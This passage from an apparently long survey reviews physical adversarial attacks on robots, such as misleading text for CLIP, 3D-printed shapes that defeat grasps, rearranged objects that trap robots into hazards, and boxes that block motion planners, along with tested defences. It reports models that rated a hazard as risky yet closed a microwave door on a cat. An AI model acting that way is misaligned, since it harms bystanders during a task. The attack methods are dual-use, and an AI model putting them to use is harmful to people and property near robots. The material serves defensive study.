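The researchers propose three changes to the robot's software, but tested none of them:

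- Store a label only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles or distances.
- Use text-recognition software to find objects with printed words on them, and check those objects in another way before storing a label.
- Run CLIP again on a new image just before the robot picks something up.

Checking again before the grasp would save the jar in the example above, because the card was gone by then. It might not have prevented many of the 40 wrong picks in the study, because the label was still in view each time and CLIP could have misread it again.

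Requiring several views would prevent errors caused by a single unlucky image. But a label readable from one position is usually readable from the next, so the benefit may be small. The rule would also make the robot miss more real objects, which pass the threshold by 0.02 at most.

Checking for printed words is the most direct of the proposals. But many tins and packets in kitchens have words on them, so the robot would often need the second check, which the researchers do not specify. The robot could compare the picture with "the word cup" as well as with "cup", as in the 2024 experiment with animals, but the household study did not try this.

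Other researchers have tried to repair CLIP itself. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that a few attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers carry written words into its final summary of a picture. Attention heads are the parts of the model that combine information from different areas of an image. Switching off at most about 10% of all heads raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on a standard set of pictures with misleading words added, and lowered it by less than one point on the ordinary pictures.

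Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled pictures. The pictures that a reading head responds to may have only a word in common, whereas those that an object-recognising head responds to look alike. Turning the reading heads' attention away from the image improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 1%. In a further version, the software suppresses a head only when its output is stronger than is usual for a picture without text. Neither group tested its repair on a robot.

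The researchers who studied household robots object that a repaired CLIP encoder will still occasionally misread a label, and that one false entry in the map is enough for the attack to work. Similarly, a car that remembers road signs only has to misread a fake one once. Repairing CLIP would therefore help much more if the robot also stopped treating a single reading as final.

Suppressing the reading heads could also make the robot less useful, because a robot that ignores writing could not pick out the box marked "aspirin" from a shelf of similar boxes. Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified models for uses in which the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of being able to read.

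## Printed shapes that a robot fails to grasp

Paint and labels change what a robot's cameras see, but a change of shape also affects how an object behaves in the gripper. A robot may recognise a bottle, reach for it correctly and still drop it. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes of shape that make a robot arm fail. They 3D-printed four altered objects, and the worst of them cut a real arm's success rate at inserting a USB plug from 90% to 22.5%.

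The researchers, two of whom work at NIST, wanted to test robots, not attack them. "Red-teaming" means deliberately looking for failures before they happen in use. Robotics researchers have used difficult shapes in this way for years. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) used eight 3D-printed objects with awkward features, such as smooth curves, to tune a grasping program. In *Adversarial Grasp Objects* (2019), Wang, Tseng and colleagues computed shapes that resemble a given object but are harder for a two-fingered gripper to hold. Some looked like dice with no two faces exactly opposite each other. According to Futurism's *Hot Potato*, the software predicted that the robot would grasp them every time, but the robot succeeded in only 13% of real trials.

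### Deforming an object within limits

Goel and colleagues start with a mesh of an ordinary object. They choose some points on it as handles, which the software moves, and others as anchors, which stay fixed. The software gives each small polygon of the mesh its own stretch or rotation, then calculates the surface that best fits all these changes. It adjusts the stretches and rotations until the handles reach their new positions. Moving a handle therefore bends the surrounding surface smoothly instead of leaving a spike. Each deformation takes about 22 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

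A vision-language model, GPT-4o, can choose the handles. The researchers give it four views of the object with numbered points, and it proposes groups of points to move. For a bowl, it suggested changing the width of the rim, the profile of the sides or the depth. It then ranks the proposals, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how useful the change would be for testing a gripper. GPT-4o did poorly on USB plugs, so people chose the handles for those.

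A shape counts as plausible if it remains a solid, recognisable version of the original. Anchors help by protecting important parts. On the USB plug, the researchers put many anchors on the connector head, the part that enters the socket, and its shape hardly changed. They can also set a limit τ on how far the handles move on average:

(1/M) Σ |dᵢ| ≤ τ

where M is the number of handles and dᵢ is the movement of handle i. Suppose that the software proposes moving two handles by 3 and 5 millimetres, an average of 4, when the limit is 2. It halves both movements, to 1.5 and 2.5 millimetres, and keeps their directions. This limits the change in millimetres, but a person may notice a 2-millimetre bump on a plug and miss one on a bottle. The researchers did not ask people whether the shapes looked suspicious.

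### Selecting harmful shapes by trial

The attacks on OpenVLA and HAMT mostly used gradients to decide how to change each colour. Goel and colleagues' simulator doesn't provide gradients for a change of shape, so their software uses trial and selection:

1. Make ten altered versions of the object by moving the handles at random.
2. Have the simulated robot attempt its task many times with each version.
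3. Keep the versions that cause the most failures and copy them.
4. Move a random half of the handles on each copy, and repeat for ten rounds.

The robot attempts 64 grasps per shape, so a search over 100 shapes requires about 6,400 simulated grasps. The search takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. The method is black-box because it needs only the success or failure of each grasp. But as with DURA's patches, an attacker would need a working copy of the robot's program to run the trials.

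The researchers tested the method on grasping 22 household objects, opening drawers and inserting a USB plug. The table shows the average relative fall in performance for the most harmful shapes, so a fall from 80% success to 20% would count as 75%. For drawers, performance means how far the robot pulled the drawer open.

| Simulated task | Fall without a movement limit | Fall with a movement limit |
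|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Opening drawers | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, using positions only | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, using depth images | 71.7% | 43.4% |

Much of this effect is possible without an elaborate search. When the researchers moved the same grasping handles at random, without selecting and refining the best shapes, the worst shapes still caused an average fall of 65.1%. An attacker who made a few dozen odd bottles in a simulator and picked those the robot grasped least successfully would therefore do fairly well.

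The simulated figures probably overstate the attack's effect somewhat, because each comes from the shape the robot grasped least often among many. If a robot's true success rate with a shape is 30%, 64 trials could easily give 24% or 36%, and the search favours shapes that happened to score low. The printed objects are a better test because the robot attempted them in new trials.

### A USB plug, a bottle and a screwdriver

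The researchers used an xArm 6 arm for the plug, which they printed in its original shape and two altered ones. For grasping, they used a Franka Panda arm with a depth camera and printed a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, each in its original shape and one altered shape. They varied the object's position between trials.

| Printed object | Trials per shape | Success with original shape | Success with altered shape |
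|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first altered shape | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| USB plug, second altered shape | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

The simulator predicted the real arm's results well, giving 25% and 45% for the two altered plugs. These falls are too large to be chance, and as in the Tex3D test, the plastic itself can't be the cause. But the test covers only three kinds of object, and Goel and colleagues warn that their simulator only approximates friction, so other shapes may transfer less well from simulation to a real arm.

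The arm failed in a different way with each of the three objects. It chose a bad place to grip the screwdriver, which is at least partly a failure of perception or planning. It gripped the bottle, but the bottle slipped. The plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket.

The plug is the clearest case of a failure in contact. The program controlling the arm received the positions of the arm's joints, the gripper and the socket, but no image of the plug, so the altered shape couldn't have caused an error in recognizing it. Unlike every attack described so far, this one didn't depend on a camera image, and software that cleaned up the robot's images would not have prevented it.

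Contact also causes many ordinary failures. In *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (2026), a robot hand picked objects out of a crowded bin. In 39.3% of its failed attempts, the hand touched the right object, which then slipped during the lift.

### Training on the shapes that caused failures

Goel and colleagues then trained the plug program further in simulation, by trial and error, on the original plug and one altered plug. They did this separately for each altered shape, and tested the results on the real arm without any further training:

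| Program | Original plug | Altered plug used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on the first shape | 85% | 90%, up from 22.5% |
| Trained further on the second shape | 95% | 82.5%, up from 55% |

This also shows that the altered plugs could fit the socket. The robot had failed because it handled them poorly, and it could learn to handle them better.

The tests don't show that the robot would cope with a new altered plug. The researchers tested each retrained program on the altered shape it had practised with. In a further simulated test, they trained one program on five shapes and tested it on the same five. An attacker could run the search again against the new program. Retraining may also have slightly worsened performance on the original plug. In simulation, it fell from 96% to 87.5% for the program trained on the first shape, although the researchers report that it was preserved.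 They did not test retraining for grasping or drawers.

### A shifted centre of mass

In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe software that starts with an object and a grip that works, then changes the object's shape to weaken that grip. They target the grip rather than the neural network that scores possible grips. They argue that fooling the network doesn't necessarily make the real grip fail, and that some robots don't use one.

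One way to do this is to move the centre of mass away from the fingers. Gravity then tries to turn the object as well as pull it down, and the fingertips need enough friction to resist both. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Peaucellier Linkage and Differential Mechanism for Linear Pinching and Self-Adaptive Grasping*, write the limit for each finger as

f² + (T/e)² ≤ (μF)²

where f is the friction force holding the object up, T is the friction torque that stops it turning, F is how hard the finger presses and μ is the coefficient of friction. The length e is the largest possible friction torque divided by the largest possible friction force. Soft fingertips have a larger e than hard ones, because they touch the object over an area and can resist twisting.

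If two fingers share a weight W equally, and the centre of mass is a horizontal distance d to one side of them, each finger must supply a force of W/2 and a torque of Wd/2. The pressing force that each finger needs is then

F = (W/2μ) · √(1 + (d/e)²)

A one-kilogram object weighs about 9.8 newtons. With μ = 0.6 and e = 1 centimetre, this gives:

| Centre of mass off to one side by | Torque from gravity | Force needed from each finger |
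|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 N·m | 8.2 N |
| 1 cm | 0.10 N·m | 11.5 N |
| 2 cm | 0.20 N·m | 18.3 N |
| 3 cm | 0.29 N·m | 25.8 N |

A gripper that presses with 15 newtons can hold the object in the first two rows, but in the last two the object turns in its fingers, even though the weight is the same in every row. Shifting the centre of mass straight down would not make the object turn, because gravity would then pull directly below the fingers. Huang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the same trend in *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips*, where the force needed rose rapidly as the gripper moved away from an object's centre of mass.

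AdvGrasp also changes the object's surface where the fingers touch it. A finger pressing straight onto a flat face needs no friction to stay in place. If the face slopes by 20°, the finger needs a friction coefficient of tan 20°, or 0.36, to avoid sliding. That uses up much of the available 0.6 and leaves less to resist a knock. At about 31°, the finger slips even without an external load.

The software combines both aims. It minimises

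LC + 10,000 · GS + 50 · roughness

where LC is the object's weight divided by the pressing force needed to hold it, and GS measures the smallest disturbance that would break the grip. The roughness penalty keeps the surface smooth. The software puts a box of control points around the object, moves the points to bend the object inside, and repeats the process five times with a finer grid each time.

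### Twenty simulated objects and two real ones

Wang and colleagues tested AdvGrasp in simulation on 20 objects, with ten two-finger grips and five three-finger grips for each. They used only grips that had lifted the original object. A grip failed if the object slipped by more than two centimetres or turned by more than 10°. The table shows their results averaged over the 20 objects.

| Average of 20 objects | Two fingers, original | Two fingers, altered | Three fingers, original | Three fingers, altered |
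|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force needed to lift 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Heaviest load at 50 N per finger | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Largest push that a 1 kg object withstood | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

The attack was unreliable for any given object. With two fingers, six of the 20 altered objects needed less force than the originals, and the force for a toy aeroplane halved from 29.2 to 14.6 newtons. An attacker could check for this in the simulator and discard those shapes. When the attack targeted only lifting and ignored resistance to knocks, it made only two objects easier to lift and raised the average force slightly more, to 27.3 newtons.

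A firm grip would also protect a robot against most of these shapes. At 50 newtons per finger, the average weight the two-finger gripper could lift was at least 1.8 kilograms for every altered object, and many household objects weigh less than that. The attack is a bigger problem for robots that grip gently to avoid crushing things.

The physical test used two of the objects, a tomato soup can and a product labelled "Dabao SOD". The researchers printed an original and an altered version of each, hollowed them out and added lead balls until each weighed one kilogram. A two-finger gripper, applying 20 newtons to the can and 30 to the other object, lifted the originals and dropped the altered versions. The researchers don't report how many times they repeated the test or how they matched the position of the lead balls between versions, although the balls probably supplied most of the weight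 and so largely determined the centre of mass. The test is much weaker evidence than Goel and colleagues' experiments, which ran 20 or 40 trials per shape.

AdvGrasp also assumes that the robot will keep using the grip that the shape was designed to defeat. That is reasonable for a factory robot that repeats one movement, but a household robot would look at the altered object and might grip it somewhere else. Goel and colleagues' robot chose a new grip for each altered bottle and screwdriver but still failed most of the time. Checking the new grip with a neural network may not help either. PointNetGPD, a network that rates grips from the shape of the surface near the fingers, failed to recognise many of AdvGrasp's bad grips as bad.

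### An object model and a chance to swap the object

To use either method, an attacker would need a 3D model of the object, a simulator with a similar gripper, and an opportunity to replace the real object. Goel and colleagues' method also requires a copy of the robot's grasping program. That may be easy to get, since the one they attacked, Contact-GraspNet, was an existing pre-trained network. AdvGrasp doesn't require the program, but the attacker would have to know where the robot will grip and roughly how hard.

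The attacker needs a fairly good 3D model of the object. Goel and colleagues' software requires a closed mesh, but scans of real objects often have holes that someone must repair first. The printed replacement would also have to look and feel like the original, since the robot's owner might notice a white plastic screwdriver sooner than a sticker on the real one.

Neither method needs a scan of the room. In the grasping simulations, Goel and colleagues moved each object by up to two centimetres in each direction and turned it by up to 45°, so the shape's effect didn't depend on one exact position. The plugging task requires more information, and they placed the real socket by hand to match its position in the simulator. Even then, the attacker would need to know only the layout of one workbench.

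An attacker may not need to change the outside of the object. *Foundation Model-Driven Grasping of Unknown Objects via Center of Gravity Estimation* (2025) reports that grasping methods designed for evenly distributed weight do significantly worse on objects made of several materials. *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) simulated two arms carrying a 2.2-kilogram box. A program trained only on boxes whose centre of mass was near the middle failed when the centre of mass moved by 13 or 23 millimetres, and the box tilted by almost 24°. A program trained on a wider range of positions carried the box in both cases. An attacker could cause a similar shift without a 3D printer by putting a weight in one end of a parcel, and the parcel would still look ordinary on camera.

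## Rearranging objects without altering them

An attacker may not need to paint, print or reshape anything. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (November 2026) moved ordinary objects already in a scene so that a harmless instruction led to an accident. For example, a robot asked to clear a desk might pull out a book with something heavy standing on it. In simulation, five robot programs caused a hazard in an average of 83.4% of trials with such layouts. Like the printed labels that fooled a household robot, the attack involves no computed pattern, and the attacker doesn't have to bring a label.

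### What counts as a successful trap

The attacker can look at the scene and move things before the robot starts. They can't change the instruction, the robot's model or its sensors, and they can't add objects. Liu and colleagues count a trap as successful if

h(Y(π, I, S)) = 0 and h(Y(π, I, T)) = 1

where π is the robot's policy, I is the instruction, S is the safe layout, T is the trap layout and Y is what happens. The function h is 1 if the result is hazardous and 0 if it isn't. T may differ from S only in the positions of existing objects, none of which moves more than half a metre, and the task must still be possible.

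The definition compares two runs, so a robot that knocks things over whatever the layout doesn't count as a victim. The attacker can't add objects, so both layouts contain the same things and a strange new object can't explain a difference between the runs.

The threat model does not list the instruction as something the attacker knows, but the method uses it as its starting point. Someone setting a trap in a real home would have to guess the robot's next task.

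### Finding layouts and checking them

The software first extracts the action and the target object from the instruction. It looks them up in a hand-written list of spatial relations that can make each action go wrong. It then tries random placements in the MuJoCo simulator and discards those that break the limits, such as placements that hide too much of the target from the robot.

For each trap, the software also makes a "null trap", a harmless rearrangement of the same objects. In the desk example, the heavy object would stand beside the book instead of on it.

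Each set of layouts then has to pass three checks:

- The trap must stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot does nothing.
- The robot's normal action must cause the hazard in the trap, but complete the task harmlessly in the other two layouts.
- Five volunteers must all agree that the layouts could plausibly occur where the robot works.

The software used the second check to select the layouts, so a robot that ignored the rearrangement and acted as usual would trigger nearly every trap and almost no null traps. The hazard rates therefore measure how rarely robots adapt to a trap, not how often a careless or random rearrangement would cause an accident.

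The volunteers judged whether a layout was plausible, not whether it was safe. In a separate test, ten volunteers saw pictures of 30 layouts with the robot's instructions and said which were hazardous. They recognised 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe layouts. Someone who knew the robot's next task and looked carefully would probably notice the danger, but a passer-by has no reason to look.

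### Seven models in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models and ACT, a policy that turns images into movements. They also tested two world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, which can predict how a scene will change.

| Model | Completed task safely, original layout | Caused hazard, trap | Caused hazard, null trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% |
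| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the models triggered traps about as often as they completed the original task, and π0, the most capable, triggered the most. Between 82.9% and 90.0% of the models' actions were identical in the safe and trap layouts. Predicting future images didn't help the world models avoid the traps.

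The null traps used the same objects in another unusual arrangement and caused almost no accidents, so the unfamiliar look of the scene can't explain why the robots failed.

A stricter measure counts a pair of trials as a success only if the robot completed the original task safely and then caused a hazard in the trap. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 55.7% to 87.1% of pairs, depending on the model.

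An attacker who can only move things has the clearest control over three of the seven types of trap, in which something rests on the target, stands in the path of a door or blocks the robot's reach. The other four are weaker examples of an attack by rearrangement, because two depend largely on how fast the robot moves an object or how deeply it grips it, and two on heat or on materials that are unsafe in a microwave. Including these four doesn't inflate the result. Across the five robot policies, the average hazard rate for the first three types was 83.0%, almost the same as for all seven.

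An attacker can also do without the hand-written list. The researchers gave GPT-5 a harmless task, a list of the objects and the original layout, and asked it to propose traps without showing it their own list. They kept two of its ideas after screening. OpenVLA, π0 and RT-2, trained to do these tasks in safe layouts, caused the hazard in 101 of 120 trials. An attacker with an ordinary chatbot and a description of the room could therefore get useful suggestions, although two tasks are a small sample.

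### Traps for real robots

In the larger of two physical tests, three models attempted one task of each type on real robots. Each figure below comes from 140 trials.

| Model | Completed task safely, original layout | Caused hazard, trap | Caused hazard, null trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 57.1% | 79.3% | 0.7% |
| π0 | 64.3% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| RDT | 55.7% | 87.1% | 2.9% |

Altogether, the robots caused a hazard in 346 of 420 trials with traps and 5 of 420 with null traps. This physical test is larger than most of those with painted or printed objects, and it has a better control. The transfer from simulation is also easier to explain, because the attack doesn't depend on colours, which printing or lighting can change.

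The real robots completed 59.0% of the original tasks, far below the rate at which they triggered traps. A robot can cause an accident without finishing its task, for example by pulling the book halfway out.

The researchers chose tasks whose hazards they could measure, repeat and safely reset, and that the robots could do in the original layout. They did not choose the tasks by how well the traps worked. But they used only one physical task of each type, so the results give little indication of how much the hazard rate varies between, for example, different objects resting on different supports.

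### A correct view followed by an unsafe action

A trap puts nothing false into the robot's data. The camera correctly shows a book with a heavy object on top of it, but the robot fails to foresee what will happen when the book moves. By contrast, when AdvOF recolours a chair, an engineer could find a false entry in the robot's map.

The evidence that the robots saw everything correctly is incomplete. All seven models identified the object they were supposed to handle in every scene, but a model could recognise a book and overlook the object on top of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate failures to predict an action's consequences from errors in perception or movement. In a further test on 200 pairs of scenes, models were much more accurate on questions such as whether one object supported another than on questions about the result of an action. This supports their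 explanation, although they don't give the figures.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that recognising a danger isn't enough to avoid it. The study tested 12 general vision-language models, including current ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator. When asked, ten models rated more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. When the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of trials. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rated closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path as risky. When it controlled the robot, its plan included keeping clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

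That case looks partly like a failure of execution, because the model's plan accounted for the cat. But in about half of the harmful trials, the models' outputs never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Harm was most common when the instruction sounded harmless and only the image showed the danger, as would be the case in a trap set by an attacker.

Liu and colleagues report that models did little better than chance at predicting whether an action would be hazardous, which seems to conflict with the 87% figure. However, the tests used different models and hazards. The 87% also covers only hazardous instructions, so a model that labeled every instruction risky would score well. Recognizing the danger to a cat may also be easier than working out which object is holding up another.

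Training robots to do more tasks doesn't solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues further trained vision-language-action models on harmless examples, the models completed more safe tasks and also caused more harm. *HazardArena* (2026) reports a similar pattern, including on a real Panda arm.

Some models recognise a hazard but don't act on it. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) edited pedestrians into the paths of simulated self-driving cars. Two of the driving models mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but mostly failed to avoid a collision.

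Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for the same gap inside three vision-language-action models by showing them videos of robots causing harm. At the moment of harm, the parts that process images and words changed more than the part that produces movements. About two thirds of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for movement and other visual changes in the videos. The models' first movements were mostly towards the danger, but without a comparison with calm scenes, this may just mean they were continuing the task.

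### Would a better map help?

If a robot works from a stored map, a more recent map would help, since the attacker could move the book after the mapping run. A map that records height would also help, because a flat map shows an object on a book the same way as an object beside it.

Accurate geometry could be enough to avoid some traps. If the map contains the microwave and the objects around it, and the software has a model of how the door swings, a planner can check whether the door will hit anything. This is ordinary collision checking, which vision-language-action models don't normally do.

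To avoid other traps, a robot needs more than geometry. A 3D map could record that one object rests on another, but the robot also needs a rule that removing the lower one makes the upper one fall. The test with 200 pairs suggests that models may identify the relation correctly and still get the consequence wrong. Heat is even harder to detect, because a hot pan can look exactly like a cold one to a colour and depth camera.

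### Obstacles that defeat a motion planner

A motion planner, which finds a path around every obstacle in the robot's 3D model, would probably avoid some of the EnvTrap collisions, but an attacker can exploit cautious planning to stop the robot. UC Irvine (2022) reported that a box, bicycle or traffic cone at the side of the road could make a driverless car stop abruptly. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020) described an attacker who disrupts a robot's planning by choosing their position near it.

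Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners*, studied two attacks that make small physical changes to a scene. One stops the planner from finding a path, even though the robot's model of its surroundings can be entirely correct. The other puts an obstacle where the robot's sensors can't detect it, leaving that model incomplete, so the planner computes a path that looks clear but leads to a collision. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* that these attacks raised failure rates to as much as 95% and collision rates to as much as 90%.

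The attacker in that study had to run the robot's planner again and again to find good positions, and aimed to block one exact position of the gripper. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, published a method in July 2026 that never consults the planner. It needs:

- the robot's dimensions and joint movements, which are often public
- the 3D geometry of the scene
- the arm's starting position and the region it has to reach

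The software samples 15,000 arm positions that don't collide with anything. It gives a higher weight to positions where the arm can move freely and has plenty of space around it. It then divides the scene into two-centimetre cells and adds each position's weight to every cell the arm would fill in that position. Many good paths pass through the cells with high totals.

The attacker then adds five-centimetre boxes one at a time, placing each where it covers the most weight not already covered. If three positions would cover 10, 9 and 6, but the second overlaps the first and would add only 2, the attacker chooses the first and then the third. All boxes must stay at least ten centimetres from the start and the goal, so the attacker can't bury the target.

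Tang and colleagues tested three planners in three simulated scenes, with 500 runs for each combination and five seconds of planning time per run. The table shows averages across the nine combinations.

| Planning success | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 86.0% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Method of Wu and colleagues | 82.8% | 72.3% | 52.6% |
| Method of Tang and colleagues | 74.3% | 46.4% | 0% |

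Adding random boxes hardly affected how often the planners failed, so their ordinary failure rate was probably about 15%. The researchers define a successful attack as one that leaves no possible path, but the test shows only that the planners found none within five seconds. A planner given a minute might find one. The difference may not matter to an attacker who wants to delay the robot.

Finding the important cells took about 21 minutes, and placing the boxes for each task then took 1.3 seconds. The older method took about 20 minutes for every task. Tang and colleagues say an attacker can reuse the first calculation in other scenes with the same robot. But the weights it produces depend partly on the space around existing obstacles, so they would be less accurate in a very different room.

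The boxes also worked against robots that don't use a motion planner. With three of these boxes, OpenVLA's success rate was 0%, compared with 43.6% with random boxes, and π0.5's was 14.2%, compared with 58.4%. These failures were more dangerous than a planner's, because a planner that finds no path reports a failure and the arm stays still, while arms controlled by these models often hesitated near a box, drifted into it and got stuck.

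In a physical test, a depth camera scanned the scene around a Rokae arm, and the software computed positions from the scan. When the researchers rigidly mounted three or five real boxes in the scene, the planner consistently failed and the arm stopped safely. They don't report the number of trials. In a workshop, a small box held in mid-air on a stand would be much more conspicuous than a book with something on top.

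One well-placed obstacle can cause a long detour for a robot that drives around a building. Szvoren and colleagues used the map, the robot's position and its destination to test an obstacle at every step of the planned route, and chose the location that made the new route longest. Journeys in a simulated warehouse took 36% longer on average. They used malicious software to insert the obstacle into the robot's map rather than placing a real one. A real box in the same place might cause a similar detour, and the attacker would then need a floor plan and the robot's route, but no access to its software.

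## Defences tested against altered objects

A defence can work at any step between the camera and the robot's movements. It can clean up an image, reject it, take another view, check an entry in the map, or train the robot's model to resist attacks. Researchers have tested most of these defences only in simulation or on edited images. Li and colleagues list physically realisable defences among the open problems for vision-language-action models. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the object to defeat it.

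### Filtering the camera image

The simplest defence is to filter each image before it reaches the robot's model, to try to destroy the computed pattern. Chen and colleagues tested four common filters against Tex3D, their textures for objects that a robot arm has to pick up. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and added noise obscures it. A median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and a reduced bit depth rounds colours to fewer levels. With these filters, the failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%, compared with 88.1% without a filter.

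These filters work best on small, fine-grained changes. Tex3D's vertex colours blend into broad areas, and the software had already optimised them to survive blur, so blurring does little to remove them. Rounding the colours doesn't help much either. If a filter reduces 256 colour levels to eight, each step is 32 levels wide. The largest change that Chen and colleagues allowed, 64 levels, still covers two steps. They report testing the filters only in simulation, although they had printed objects for a real arm.

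A filter can work better against a less capable attacker. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of protecting a classifier from computed patterns on scanned objects. JPEG compression lowered the success rate of a 3D texture attack only from 96.19% to 94.76%, but it lowered the rate from 68.03% to 15.73% when the attacker could only submit images and observe the results. Compression also reduced accuracy on unaltered objects from 88.17% to 83.22%.

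Other filters detect the patch and blank it out. In the CARLA driving simulator, Yang and colleagues tested a version of one such filter, PatchZero, trained on computed patches. Against a noisy-looking patch on the side of a vehicle, it raised the detector's average precision from 28.47% to 76.10%, close to the 80.97% without an attack. An attacker can get past this filter with a camouflage pattern in four colours taken from the surroundings, which left average precision at 40.51% with the filter and 38.87% without it.

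### Checking for sensitivity to noise

Islam and colleagues, who redirected a robot by editing its stored photographs, also proposed a way to detect the edits. Their software adds faint random noise to an image and measures how far its CLIP features move. The features of an edited image move much further, probably because the edit depends on a precise combination of tiny pixel changes, which noise easily disrupts. With a suitable threshold, the software correctly classified 96.3% of a balanced set of original and edited images, with an F1 score of 0.961. If that score counts edited images as positives, the software missed about 7 in every 100 edited images and hardly ever flagged an original.

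This result probably doesn't carry over to painted objects. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.00001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one colour level in an ordinary image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the noise was roughly 400 times smaller than one level. The method's useful range ended at 0.002, half a level, and a real camera often adds more noise than that.

A pattern on a real chair has to keep working despite the camera's noise. An attacker who optimises for varied conditions therefore selects patterns that noise hardly affects, while the detector looks for patterns that noise affects strongly. The Tex3D tests support this, since adding noise to the images hardly reduced the failure rate. Islam and colleagues leave physical objects to later work and warn that the useful noise range may differ between sets of images. They also didn't test an attacker who knew about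 the detector. The method looks more promising as a check for tampering with a robot's files than as a defence against painted objects.

### Moving the camera to get another view

A robot that can move doesn't have to decide from one image. Yang and colleagues' own defence, Rein-EAD, uses one network to combine the current image with a memory of earlier ones and name the object. A second network uses that memory to choose where the camera should look from next. The second network learns by trial and error in a simulator, and receives a reward after each move:

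r = L(before) − γ · L(after)

L measures the error in the robot's answer, and γ, set to 0.95 in the object tests, slightly reduces the weight of the later error. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, a new view of a chair that raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers L from 1.61 to 0.51. The reward is then 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.51 = 1.12. A view that lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.10 gives a reward of −0.58. The robot needs the right label only during training.

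An earlier version, EAD, chose each view to reduce uncertainty as much as possible in the next step, and it often returned to earlier views. Rein-EAD learns to choose a whole series of views, with up to 16 steps in the face-recognition tests.

The main object test used 1,192 scanned objects in 176 categories. The computed pattern covered 20% of the box around the object as seen from the front. The camera could move up to 90° to either side, or upward until it looked straight down.

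| Defence | Correct without an attack | Success of 3D texture attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.17% | 96.19% | 100% |
| PatchZero, trained on computed patches | 88.00% | 7.53% | 80.65% |
| Classifier trained on patched images | 87.33% | 7.30% | 59.75% |
| Rein-EAD | 88.93% | 4.34% | 28.96% |

The 3D texture attack averaged over the robot's whole range of viewpoints but targeted the ordinary classifier, and it succeeded against Rein-EAD 4.34% of the time. An adaptive attack that also took account of the network that combines the views succeeded almost seven times as often, although Rein-EAD still did much better than the other defences. The 4.34% applies to an attacker who doesn't know that the robot will look again, so the adaptive result is the better guide to a determined attacker with full access.

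Taking more pictures is not a sufficient defence by itself. In Yang and colleagues' face-recognition tests, an attack designed to work from a range of angles succeeded in 76.77% of cases when the camera moved at random and an ordinary recognition model combined the views. When a network trained to combine views replaced that model, and the camera still moved at random, the rate fell to 30.77%. Letting EAD choose the views reduced it to 11.34%, and the full Rein-EAD reduced it to 7.37%. Most of the improvement came from learning to combine the images, which suggests that a semantic map that only averages its readings would gain much less from extra views.

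Rein-EAD also benefited because most of each test object kept its ordinary surface, so the robot could find a view in which the pattern was small or hidden. The researchers limited the camera's movement in the face tests to prevent this kind of "cheating", but allowed it to turn a full 90° in the object tests. Rein-EAD might not have this advantage against a repainted chair, because an attacker who recolours the whole object, as in AdvOF, leaves no side with its ordinary surface.

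In CARLA, Rein-EAD kept average precision between 81.97% and 82.86% against four attacks, including the camouflage that PatchZero missed. But its training included all 41 vehicle models used in the test, although in different places, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar vehicle.

Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in Rein-EAD. It kept classifying a green doll as broccoli when a patch covered the doll's face, because the patch hid the features needed to recognise the doll. Its predictions also remained uncertain when an attack coincided with other unfamiliar conditions.

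The tests ran in simulation, without the delays of moving a real machine. A household robot may have the time and space to drive around a chair to see it from other angles, but a car can't circle a road sign, and a robot arm with a fixed overhead camera can't change its view. Li and colleagues point out that when milliseconds matter, a safety check can take so long that even a correct decision comes too late.

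### Comparing views, depth and map entries

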